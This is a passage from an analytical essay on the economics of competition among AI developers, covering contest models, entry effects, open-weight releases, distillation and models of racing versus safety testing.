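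The principle fails once luck matters enough. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that it does not apply to a Tullock contest with decisiveness at 1. In that contest, with the same three strengths, adding the strongest contestant raises total effort from 0.47 to 0.82. The hope that one dominant AI developer would slow the others down therefore depends on a race in which effort nearly always beats luck and a developer that is behind has little hope of a lucky breakthrough.

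### Leaders that commit first

In all these contests the developers choose their efforts at the same time. A leader might instead commit first, for example by signing public contracts for data centers that it can't easily cancel. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) found that when two players are unequal, a favorite that can commit first puts in more effort than it otherwise would, while an underdog that can commit first puts in less.

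Committing first can reverse the effect of an entrant. Here the leader has a strength of 1.5 and each rival a strength of 1, in a Tullock contest with decisiveness at 1:

| | All choose at once: leader's chance | All choose at once: leader's effort | Leader commits first: leader's chance | Leader commits first: leader's effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 60% | 0.36 | 75% | 0.56 |
| Two rivals | 50% | 0.38 | 100% | 1.00 |

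The second rival hurts the leader when everyone chooses at once, but raises the leader's chance of winning when the leader commits first. In that case, the leader responds by putting in enough effort to keep both rivals out, because each extra unit of effort has more effect when it discourages two rivals instead of one. The leader has to put in much more effort to win more often, and its expected profit falls from 0.56 to 0.50. Victory is certain only because the formula is simple, but the example shows that the leader's chance of winning can rise even as the race becomes more intense.

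Something similar happens in the patent race that *Innovation by Leaders* (Etro, 2004) studies. Each firm pays a fixed cost, F, to enter and then pays for its research as it goes. The leader already has a profitable product, which the next discovery will make obsolete no matter which firm makes it. The leader therefore has less incentive to innovate than the other firms do, which economists call the replacement effect.

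If all the firms choose their research spending at the same time, the leader spends less than each entrant, and nothing once enough entrants have joined. If the number of rivals is fixed and the leader commits first, it spends even less than it would if they all chose together. Firms in this kind of race speed up when a rival does, so by going slowly the leader also slows the others and keeps its old product profitable for longer.

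With free entry, a leader that commits first does the opposite. New firms keep joining until joining no longer pays, and this fixes the overall chance per month that somebody makes the discovery. If the leader does more research, fewer firms enter, and the overall chance stays the same. The leader can no longer protect its old product by holding back, so it might as well try to win. In Lee and Wilde's notation, where h′ is what an extra dollar a month adds to the arrival rate and V is the prize, each entrant spends up to the point where

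h′·(V − F) = 1

while the leader goes on until

h′·V = 1

Since extra spending has diminishing returns, the leader spends more. If the arrival rate grows with the square root of spending and the cost of entry is a fifth of the prize, the leader spends 56% more than each entrant, which gives it a 25% higher arrival rate.

So the threat of entry matters more than the number of firms already racing. But free entry describes frontier AI poorly, since joining costs billions of dollars and only a handful of companies have managed it. Etro allows the number of firms to be a fraction, and acknowledges that this works well only when the fixed cost is small and there are many firms. With a high fixed cost and large existing profits, the leader could still spend less than its rivals. The result also requires the leader to commit first. If an entrant committed before it, the old leader would do no research.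 *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* adds that both results about leaders may change if the winner has to share the reward.

The free-entry result probably fits the market for smaller and cheaper models better than it fits the frontier. Many companies can enter the market for smaller models, so if a leader holds back, another company will soon fill the gap.

### How programmers of different skill reacted

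Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) tested the prediction that the strongest contestants speed up while others slow down in *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, using data from TopCoder's programming contests. Earlier analysis of these contests had found that average scores fall in larger rooms. The 2016 paper examined how each programmer's reaction depended on skill.

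The study used data from 755 rooms in 32 TopCoder events with cash prizes, held between 2005 and 2007. The 2,775 programmers, all from TopCoder's higher-skilled division, took part 14,042 times in total. TopCoder opened as few rooms as it could while keeping each to 20 people or fewer, so room size depended on the remainder when that day's entrants were divided by 20, which is close to random. It then assigned programmers to rooms at random. Larger rooms are therefore unlikely to have attracted different kinds of programmers.

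The theory behind the test differs slightly from the Tullock contest. It assumes that programmers know their own skill exactly but have only a rough idea of everyone else's on a given problem, and that a newcomer is most likely to be of middling skill. It predicts that the weakest programmers will hardly react, since they were going to lose anyway. Those in the middle will try less hard, because the newcomer is probably one more close competitor, and the best will try somewhat harder to stay ahead.

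Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms of 17 competitors with rooms of 19. The two extra competitors had no detectable effect on the scores of the least skilled, lowered the scores of those in the middle and raised the scores of the most skilled. Only about 5% of the observations, or roughly one person per room, were in the range where scores rose. They repeated the comparison for all 15 pairs of room sizes. Twelve gave statistically significant results with a similar pattern, and the other three showed almost no effect.

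They also fitted the theoretical model to the data and used it to predict the effect of a larger change. Going from 14 competitors to 25 would lower the average score by 41 points, from a typical level of about 270, and raise the highest score by 386 points. These simulations go beyond the data, since no real room had fewer than 15 people or more than 20. The range for the increase in the highest score is wide, from 284 to 552 points.

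This is fairly strong evidence that added rivals affect strong and weak contestants differently, because the random assignment rules out most other explanations. It is weaker evidence for the exact rule that only a contestant with a better than even chance of winning speeds up, because even the best programmer in a room of 18 people probably wins less than half the time. The added competitors also weren't necessarily weak, so the study can't show what happens when everyone knows that the extra competitor is well behind.

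Who the rivals are seems to matter as well as how many there are. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) used data on 16,846 programmers and more than 4.6 million encounters between them. On average, programmers did better when chance placed them in a field of people they had a history of rivalry with. The benefit was larger for more skilled programmers, while less skilled ones did worse. If companies behave similarly, a new challenger should motivate a strong leader most when the two already see each other as rivals.

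There is less evidence on the other half of the committed-entrant example, in which the leader relaxes once its rival is weaker. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Casas-Arce and Martínez-Jerez of a multi-period contest in which leaders reduced their effort as their lead grew. That fits the prediction, though a growing lead is not quite the same as a weaker opponent.

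## Whether AI is one prize or a continuing market

Most of the contests described so far end when somebody wins, and the losers get little or nothing. AI developers also earn money along the way. Anthropic sells access to each model it releases, and it keeps many of its customers when OpenAI has the better model for a few weeks. In a market like this, what matters is how much an advance adds to a developer's profit:

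incentive to advance = profit with the advance − profit without it

A rival can change either term. The table uses invented numbers for a developer that earns 60 a year from its present model and would earn 100 from a better one.

| Situation | Profit without the advance | Profit with it | Incentive to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rival | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| A rival matches the present model but couldn't match the better one | 20 | 90 | 70 |
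| A rival quickly copies whatever the developer sells | 30 | 50 | 20 |

A rival that cuts a developer's profits on its current model gives the developer more reason to build a better one, which economists call the escape-competition effect. But if the rival can copy the better model too, the developer earns less from innovating and has less reason to advance.

### What an incumbent and a newcomer stand to gain

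The replacement effect, which held back the leader in Etro's patent race, comes from a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) explains the argument by comparing profits before and after an innovation. If a monopolist earns 80 and a new product would raise that to 100, it gains 20. A newcomer that could take over the whole market with the same product would gain 100.

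Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist may have more to lose than a newcomer has to gain. Suppose a monopoly earns 100, but two competing firms would earn only 40 each because competition lowers prices. If a newcomer enters, the monopolist loses 60 and the newcomer gains 40. Awaya and Krishna note in *Startups and Upstarts* (2019) that the monopolist has more at stake than the newcomer whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined.

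The arguments disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens if the incumbent, the firm already in the market, does nothing. In Arrow's example it goes on earning 80. In Gilbert and Newbery's, the newcomer makes the advance instead. One can combine them by letting q be the chance that a newcomer succeeds if the incumbent holds back. If the newcomer's success would leave each firm with 40, then

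incumbent's gain = 100 − [80(1 − q) + 40q] = 20 + 40q

The newcomer gains 40, so the incumbent has the stronger incentive when q is above one half. For a frontier developer, q is probably close to 1. OpenAI can't protect an old model's sales by delaying a new one if Anthropic or Google will soon release something better. The replacement effect should therefore be weak among close rivals, but stronger for a leader that nobody could catch.

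Evidence from other industries supports both arguments. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied makers of hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998. The incumbents had strong reasons to preempt newcomers and could innovate at much lower cost, but they still innovated later than the newcomers. Their reluctance to displace their own products, known as the replacement effect, explains at least 51% of the difference in timing. According to Awaya and Krishna, the published version attributes about 60% of the turnover among firms to this effect.

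Griffith and Van Reenen's earlier work with Richard Blundell fits Gilbert and Newbery's argument better. Among listed British firms, those with larger market shares innovated more. An innovation also raised a firm's stock-market value more if the firm already had a large market share, as expected if part of the innovation's value came from keeping rivals out. But industries produced more innovations after they became more open to imports or less concentrated, so the results don't suggest that monopoly is best for innovation.

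### Weak rivals and equal ones

In a continuing market, weak rivals and strong ones can have opposite effects on a leader. The Cournot model, a standard model of competition in which each firm chooses how much to sell, illustrates this. Suppose the price is 100 minus total sales. The leader has a unit cost of 30 and could make an advance that cuts it to 20. The lower cost stands in for a better AI model, since either would let the leader offer customers more for their money. Weak rivals have a unit cost of 50, and equal rivals have a unit cost of 30.

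| Number of rivals | Leader's gain from the advance, weak rivals | Leader's gain from the advance, equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 375 | 375 |
| One | 444 | 356 |
| Two | 469 | 319 |
| Three | 480 | 288 |

Rivals give the leader sales to take, which makes an advance more valuable. They also leave it with fewer sales of its own, so it saves less money when its costs fall. In this example, a weak entrant makes the leader try harder, because the leader keeps most of the market and the first effect is larger. When the entrant is as strong as the leader, the second effect is larger and the leader tries less hard.

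The table assumes that rivals don't advance if the leader doesn't. If one equal rival would otherwise make the advance, and only one firm can have it, the leader gains 500 from making it instead of 356. This is Gilbert and Newbery's effect again, and it is large enough to reverse the result for equal rivals. A strong competitor such as OpenAI may therefore put pressure on Anthropic mainly through what it is about to release, while a weak competitor may do so mainly through the customers it has now.

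### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which more competition makes some firms try harder and others give up. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Level firms can partly collude to keep prices high, and competition is stronger the less they collude. A follower can catch up through its own research or by copying. The leader does no research because the model assumes that if it moved ahead again, the follower would immediately copy its previous technology.

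Applying their formulas to an invented case, in which a leader earns 0.5 a year and a follower has a copying rate of 0.25 a year, gives:

| Profit of a level firm, as a share of a leader's | Research rate of each level firm | Follower's research rate | Share of time the firms are level | Advances a year, including catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no price competition) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 39% | 0.785 |
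| 35% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 33% | 0.793 |
| 0% (fierce price competition) | 0.78 | 0.26 | 25% | 0.772 |

As competition grows, firms that are level with their rivals do more research to escape it. Followers do less, because catching up would only bring them into a market where nobody earns much. Firms also spend less of their time level, because one takes the lead sooner and the follower takes longer to catch up. The drop in followers' research therefore has a larger effect on total research when competition is already strong, so the total rises and then falls. In this example, though, the total barely changes, because level firms raise their research rate by 56% and followers cut theirs by a third, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

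Aghion and colleagues found the same inverted U in data on 311 firms in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins, after allowing for the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, close to the middle of their sample. Because innovation can itself change profit margins, they also used changes in competition that came from privatizations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority, and still found an inverted U.

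Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalyzed Aghion and colleagues' data and found that the inverted U held up, but had major concerns about using patents to measure innovation. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers instead. Aghion and colleagues' main estimate also assumes the same curve for all 17 industries. That is a strong assumption, because their theory implies that the peak should come at a higher level of competition in industries where firms are technologically closer together.

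Even if the curve is right, it doesn't give a best number of AI developers, because two companies that undercut each other's prices can have lower margins than six that don't. The difference between level firms and followers is more useful. It suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have traded the lead, would respond to falling profits by trying harder to get ahead, while a company that is always catching up may decide that the effort isn't worth the cost.

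### Entry close to the frontier and far behind it

New firms can have a similar mix of effects. In *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2007) studied what happened to 5,161 British-owned business sites in 180 industries when foreign companies opened new sites between 1987 and 1993. In their theory, a firm close to the technological frontier can survive an advanced newcomer by innovating, so the threat makes it innovate more. A firm far behind will probably lose to the newcomer anyway, so it has less reason to invest.

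They measured distance from the frontier by comparing productivity in each British industry with the same industry in the United States. They then looked at the effect of raising the share of an industry's workers employed by new foreign entrants by half a percentage point:

| British industry's position | Effect on existing sites' yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Close to the frontier | +2.0 percentage points |
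| In the middle | +0.7 points |
| Far behind | −0.6 points |

These effects are large, since productivity grew by only about 1% a year on average. Foreign companies choose which industries to enter, which could distort the comparison, but the pattern remained when Aghion and colleagues used only the entry that European and British reforms had encouraged. Patents by 174 listed firms followed the same pattern, so British firms near the frontier probably did not improve only by copying the newcomers.

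New British firms had no measurable effect on productivity growth or patents at existing firms. Aghion and colleagues think this is because most new domestic firms are behind the frontier and spend their first years struggling to survive. The result is some of the best evidence that weak entrants don't make established firms try harder. But a typical new British manufacturer was much less of a threat than Moonshot is, whose models are only months behind the best.

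If AI follows the same pattern, a new developer at the frontier would push Anthropic and OpenAI to go faster and might lead companies further back to give up. The evidence is about whole industries, however, so it is a weak guide to how two companies in the same industry react to a newcomer. For example, a British industry could be far behind its American counterpart and still have a clear leader at home.

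### Intel, AMD and the makers of disk drives

Detailed studies of single industries can account for how customers buy and what research costs. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) examines Intel and AMD, which together sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. In its model, the companies choose prices and research spending each quarter, and customers decide when to replace their chips. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to actual prices, sales and chip improvements from 1993 to 2004, then used it to calculate what would have happened without AMD.

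| Companies in the market | Chance in each quarter that the best chip improves by one step |
|---|---|
| Intel alone | 62.4% |
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% |
| Intel and an equally strong copy of Intel | 50.1% |

Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster without AMD. It would also have charged about 50% more, leaving customers worse off by $12 billion a year. A rival as strong as Intel would have slowed innovation more than AMD did, because fierce price competition would have reduced what each company earned from its research.

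Even without a rival, Intel would have kept innovating because it had to compete with the chips it had already sold. Processors don't wear out quickly, and 82% of the personal computers people bought in 2004 replaced older ones. A monopolist could sell to these customers only by offering something better. When Goettler and Gordon assumed that more buyers were new, Intel innovated less as a monopolist than it did with a rival. The same happened when they assumed that customers cared much more about quality and less about price.

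AI customers usually pay by the month or by use, so old models don't compete with new ones the way old chips did. A market with many new users also gives a monopolist less need to improve. Both differences suggest that rivals speed up an AI leader more than AMD sped up Intel. But when Goettler and Gordon modeled chips that lose quality faster, innovation fell more with two equal companies than with one, so we can't safely assume that competition matters more whenever products are short-lived. Their study is evidence that a rival can slow a leader down, but it is weaker evidence that this happens in AI.

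In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) studied how innovation changed as the number of disk-drive makers worldwide fell from about a dozen to three over 20 years. There were too few mergers to compare directly, so they estimated a model in which firms take turns to innovate, buy a rival, leave or carry on. They inferred the cost of each choice from what firms did, then calculated how firms would behave with different numbers of competitors.

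A firm's incentive to innovate rose with the number of competitors but leveled off beyond four or five firms. In an LSE Business Review blog post, Igami and Uetake explain that a strong firm doesn't care whether a 13th competitor survives. A weak firm in a crowded market may not invest because it expects to leave soon anyway.

Igami and Uetake's 2019 slides also give the number of innovations in their model under different merger rules. The industry produces 45.5 innovations if the government allows every merger, 47.8 if it blocks mergers once only two firms remain, 48.8 if it blocks them once three remain, and 50.5 if it blocks them once six remain. The differences are modest partly because weak firms can still go out of business when they can't sell themselves to a rival.

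With five leading frontier developers, AI may already be near the flat part of this curve. If it resembles disk drives, a sixth developer would make little difference to the others, but losing two or three could weaken the pressure on those that remained. The comparison has limits. Buyers treated drives from different makers as nearly identical, and Lerner's study of the industry's early years found that trailing firms improved the most. Still, the leveling-off matches the intuition that a leader pays attention to only a few competitors.

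### Releasing early to keep customers

Winning customers first is worth more if they stay. Choi and colleagues model this with two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it and release it later. If a system turns out to be unsafe, its maker pays for part of the damage. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives.

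Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe one earns 1 in each period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker 5. Releasing now without testing then loses money on average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If tests would reveal any danger, the firms would do best to agree to wait. Whether they would wait without an agreement depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps. Assuming a 72% chance that both systems are safe, and counting both periods equally, Choi and colleagues' formulas give three outcomes:

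- **Less than 64% of the market.** Both firms wait.
- **Between 64% and 78%.** Each firm waits if it expects the other to wait, but releases early if it expects the other to do so.
- **More than 78%.** Both firms release early, whatever they expect.

In the middle range, a firm has more reason to release early when its rival does, because the two would split the market and each would take only half of the expected loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. An announcement from one developer could start such a race even though both would prefer to wait.

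The model has only two equal firms, so it can't show what a third would do. It does show that customer loyalty can cause a race to release even without a final prize. If customers could switch developers easily, a firm that released early would keep less of the market and have less reason to skip testing.

### Whether a lead in AI lasts

Choi and colleagues give several reasons why an early leader in AI might stay ahead. More users provide more data for improving a model, and the improvements attract more users. AI agents that learn a customer's habits and fit into its daily work become harder to replace. The cost of frontier models is rising so fast that the market may support fewer developers over time. But Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright have argued that the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if a model soon learns most of what it can from its users' data.

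AI could stop being a continuing market, mainly because AI can speed up AI research. A lab with better models than its rivals, including ones it hasn't released, may develop the next generation faster and so increase its lead. If this effect became strong enough, the market would turn into a race for one prize.

Early leads in AI don't seem to have compounded strongly so far. The top position on Epoch AI's index has changed hands often, and the best open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the frontier. If leads compounded strongly, we would expect them to last longer and the gaps to grow faster. This evidence is a weaker guide to the future, because the compounding should increase as AI does more of the research. Compounding could also separate Anthropic and OpenAI from everyone else without deciding which of them wins.

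The difference in ability between leader and follower can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year on the same index, a four-month lag equals 4.7 points. At the pace from April to November 2026, it would equal about 7.4 points, if the November score is comparable. A follower that copies as quickly as before would then have a noticeably worse product, and the leader could charge more for being ahead.

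How much customers will pay for a better system depends on what they use AI for. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which a system can notice and correct its mistakes, such as much programming, from tasks in which one mistake can do lasting harm, such as setting a dose of medicine. In its model, a task has several stages, all of which must succeed, and a system may get extra attempts at each stage.

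For example, take a task with 100 stages, a leading model that gets each stage right 99.9% of the time and a cheaper one that does so 95% of the time. If the models are otherwise able to handle a task of that length, their chances of completing it are:

| | Leading model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| No second chances | 90% | 0.6% |
| Up to two more attempts at each stage | Nearly 100% | 99% |

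Customers who can check the work and try again have little reason to pay more for the leading AI model, unlike customers who can't check. A follower could therefore take much of the market for software while the leader keeps charging more elsewhere. This argument comes from a theoretical model, which doesn't measure how much of the market falls into each group. The theory also implies that having more users gives a developer a lasting technical advantage only if it can learn from their use how to do hard tasks better. Otherwise, a large company may keep its customers because leaving is inconvenient, and developers may still race for market share even when the next AI model adds little value.

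A developer may race as if there will be one lasting winner without being confident that there will be. Suppose leading the market brings in an extra $200 million a month, so reaching the next model a month sooner is worth about that much. With Gan's inputs, a month's head start over one otherwise evenly matched rival also raises a lab's chance of winning a final prize by about 1.9 percentage points. That increase is worth another $200 million if the prize is about $11 billion. If the developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that such a prize exists, the prize would have to be about $107 billion to add the same value, which is not much for someone who expects AI to do most human work.

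In that example, adding a third lab level with the other two would reduce the value of a month's head start in the final contest by about 11%, because each lab would be less likely to win. In the continuing market, the third lab could raise or lower the value of being ahead, depending on whether it reduced developers' profits more on the models they sell now or on the ones they are about to release.

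## Open-weight releases: lower profits, faster followers

Moonshot began selling access to its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. It published the model's trained parameters on July 27, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. Other companies can now sell access to K3 too, so a company like Anthropic competes with every cloud provider that hosts it as well as with Moonshot.

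Nobody can charge much more for an open-weight model than it costs to run, because another host could undercut them. In July DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) for its V4 Flash model, but Hindustan Times found another host selling the same model for $0.18. A leader also can't get rid of an open-weight model by buying the model's maker or driving it out of business, since other people already have copies. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, K3 would still be available, but it would soon be far behind the frontier.

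An open-weight release also helps other developers learn, because they can study the model's design, train it further or use it to produce data for their own models. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

An open-weight model can lower what a leader earns from being ahead, which should weaken the incentive to race. It can also help others catch up, which may strengthen that incentive.

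### What an upgrade is worth next to a free model

A simple model from a 2024 online debate supports the view that open models reduce racing. One closed developer sells to identical customers, who could all use the best open model for nothing. The developer can therefore charge only for what its own model adds:

price = value of the closed model − value of the best open model

Suppose the closed model is worth 15 a day to each customer, and an upgraded version would be worth 20.

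| Value of the open model | Revenue from the present model | Revenue from the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 14 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 17 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

When the open model improves from 10 to 14, the developer loses most of its revenue but would still gain as much from upgrading, because the price falls equally for the old version and the new one. When the open model reaches 17, the old version earns nothing, so further improvement in the open model only lowers the revenue from the upgrade. If upgrading cost the equivalent of 4 a day, the developer would upgrade with the open model at 10 or 14, but not at 17. The escape-competition effect doesn't appear here because it requires a rival that reduces revenue from the old product more than from the new one.

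The developer must also consider future open models. Suppose today's open model is worth 10, but a better one, worth 17, will arrive in 100 days. Over a year, upgrading now brings in 5 a day for the first 100 days and 3 a day for the other 265, or 1,295 per customer. Without the better open model, it would bring in 1,825.

That makes the upgrade a worse investment, but each day the developer loses during the first 100 days still costs it 5. So an open model can make a company less willing to start a project but no less hurried once it has started.

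The model has only one closed developer and one kind of customer. The next table shows how much the developer gains from upgrading when those assumptions change.

| Situation | Open model worth 10 | Open model worth 14 | Open model worth 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A second closed developer has a model worth 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| A second closed developer has a model worth 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
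| Customers have different tastes | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Half the customers need nothing better than 14, and the developer sells one model | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The same customers, but the developer keeps selling the old model too | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

With a second closed developer, only the customer's best alternative affects the price. If that developer already has a model worth 18, an open model worth 17 makes no difference. This fits the view that only the closest rival matters, and it suggests that K3 has little effect on what Anthropic can charge customers who would otherwise choose OpenAI. A second closed developer also adds a reason to hurry that the open model doesn't. If both were upgrading to models worth 20, only the first to finish would earn anything from the upgrade, and only until the second finished, when competition would eliminate the gain.

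In the fourth row, each customer prefers one model or the other for its own reasons, by any amount up to 5. Improving the open model now reduces the developer's gain from upgrading, even while the open model is behind, because the developer has fewer customers to sell the upgrade to.

The fifth row is the only case where a better open model makes upgrading more attractive. When the open model is worth 10, the developer can sell its present model to everyone at 4. Upgrading adds little, because the developer would have to give up half of its customers to charge the others more. An open model worth 14 takes away the undemanding customers, so the developer loses nothing by concentrating on the rest. But this effect depends on the developer selling only one model. It disappears in the last row, which is more realistic because OpenAI and Anthropic sell cheaper models alongside their best ones.

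So the original result holds up fairly well for profits, because a better open model usually leaves the reward for upgrading unchanged or reduces it.

### Why developers might race anyway

Critics of the model mostly accept its arithmetic but think it leaves out other reasons to race. The most obvious is that an open model makes it easier to train a competitive closed one, because a company that is a year behind can start from what others have published. But the open model also lowers the price that company could charge, so it isn't clear whether more companies would try.

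Unlike companies, governments don't need to make a profit. A government that thinks it is too far behind to compete may spend its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI instead. But if its researchers can get close to the frontier by studying an open model, it may decide to compete. Low prices wouldn't discourage a government that believed the first country to get a certain distance ahead would win economically and militarily.

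This seems to be the best objection, though there is little evidence that it happens. Singapore's national AI program is building its main model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, to get capabilities it would have struggled to develop alone. But adapting someone else's model is much cheaper than racing for the frontier, and having a good free model could also make a government feel less need to race.

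An open release may also lead other developers to release their own models sooner. A company that would like AI progress to slow down may still want to have the best open model, for prestige or to keep its users. If someone else publishes a better one, the company has a reason to release its next model earlier. Similarly, a cautious closed developer may hold back partly because it doesn't want to go far beyond what is already public, and a strong open model would remove that reason. Both effects are plausible, but they would affect release dates more than the speed of research.

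Finally, founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident of success. They may respond to a free rival model by working harder to stay ahead, long after a more detached investor would have concluded there was less money to be made.

### Publishing everything at once

Gan reaches a stronger conclusion: if every lab published every capability finding immediately, they would stop racing altogether. All the labs would then be working on a single shared frontier. With three labs, the results are:

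| Situation | Compute going to capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Being first no longer helps a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Labs publish everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Publication removes the contest because each discovery advances a lab's rivals as much as the lab itself, so working faster does not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize.

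A shared frontier also changes how a lab weighs danger against speed. A racing lab counts only its own third of the danger but gets the full benefit of its own speed. On a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so its benefit from speed shrinks to match the share of the danger it counts. The lab then makes the same trade-off as a single company running the whole industry.

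The 0.06% figure is not a reliable forecast, because it depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the coordinated share would be 0.72%. Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals, and real companies would probably do more research than the model predicts in order to improve their products. The more useful result is that publication reduces racing in the model by removing the private advantage from a discovery, and any advantage that remains brings back some of the race.

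Gan notes three ways in which that can happen:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes after four months has a head start until then. With Gan's inputs, a four-month head start would raise its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 40%.
- **Private research.** If a lab keeps some findings to itself, it can combine them with everything the others have published and get ahead.
- **Foreign rivals.** Labs in another country can use the published findings without publishing their own. Gan's model leaves these labs out.

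Today's open-weight releases are far from this ideal. Most of the companies that publish are behind, so the leaders keep their advantage and can also learn from their followers. Publication could remove OpenAI's and Anthropic's reason to race each other only if it included their newest methods.

### How openness can tighten a race

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness is likely to make the last stage of a race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the frontier and the leader will have less time before others catch up.

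This matters because some safety work may be possible only once a system is nearly finished. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a one-year lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead could not. A small lead also makes it harder to use safety measures that slow the system down or limit what it can do. The more developers there are close to the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

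Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result when teams know each other's capabilities, since the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If openness cuts that lead by two-thirds, the leader's safety level also falls by two-thirds.

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. Both expect openness to bring developers level. In Gan's model they stay level because each lab also publishes its last discovery, so none can win by pulling ahead. Bostrom worries about a race in which developers are level at the start of the final stretch but one can still finish it alone. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either secrecy or full publication, because it closes the gaps between developers but still rewards whoever takes the last step in private.

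Openness could also change who is able to take that step. If a developer had to make every discovery itself, a large group would have a big advantage. Bostrom suggests that if the final breakthrough were instead one idea added to a shared body of knowledge, a group's chance of making it would be roughly proportional to its size, which would give small groups better odds. But if computing power is the main obstacle, sharing ideas most helps the developers that already have the most chips. AI in 2026 looks more like the case where computing power is the obstacle, since five companies have far more of it than anyone else.

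Anthropic and OpenAI have traded the lead within weeks, while the best open-weight models are months behind. For now, then, open-weight models aren't what makes the race between the two companies close. Open-weight developers would matter much more if the leaders agreed to slow down together.

### Learning from the leader's own releases

Followers can also learn from models whose weights are secret. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only a paying customer's access. The follower gets some of the results of the leader's expensive research without repeating it.

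American developers repeatedly complained about distillation in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of improperly taking data from their systems to speed up competing models, according to The Week's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3, the Chinese AI model spooking Silicon Valley*. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House sharpened its accusations and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. Developers usually complain that distillation breaks their terms of service rather than copyright law, because it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights.

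It is hard to tell how much distillation helps. The Week quotes Stanford professor Graham Webster as saying that distillation alone can't explain China's progress and that "real innovation" is going on. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thinks distillation isn't enough to explain K3's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, although OpenAI has complained about the practice.

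Distillation probably helps followers stay close to the leader more than it helps them overtake it. A follower can copy only what the leader has released, and has to find the next advance itself. So distillation should reduce the leader's profits more than its chance of being first.

What the leader gains by releasing a model early depends on how the open developer catches up. Suppose an upgrade brings in $5 a day from each customer until an open model matches it. If the open developer will match it on a fixed date through its own research, each day's delay costs the leader $5 per customer. If the open developer instead needs 120 days after the release to copy the upgrade, the leader earns $600 per customer whether it releases in March or June, and an earlier release only brings in the money sooner.

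That argument applies only to releases, and only if no closed rival is about to offer something similar. A leader worried about copying could keep its best model private and use it for its own research. The threat of distillation might then delay public releases without slowing the race, and outsiders would know less about how far ahead the leader was.

### Why companies and governments give models away

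A closed-weight developer may drop out of a race when profits fall. Whether an open-weight developer would do the same depends on why it gives its models away.

Some companies that release open models make their money from other products and services. @IT summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which points out that Nvidia's open models help it sell chips, IBM's help it sell consulting and software, and Alibaba's and Google's bring customers to their cloud services. Low model prices can even help such companies, since people who pay less for a model may use more computing power.

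Moonshot had a more immediate reason to publish K3's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers that Moonshot couldn't. A developer short of chips may give up only sales it couldn't have made anyway by releasing its weights.

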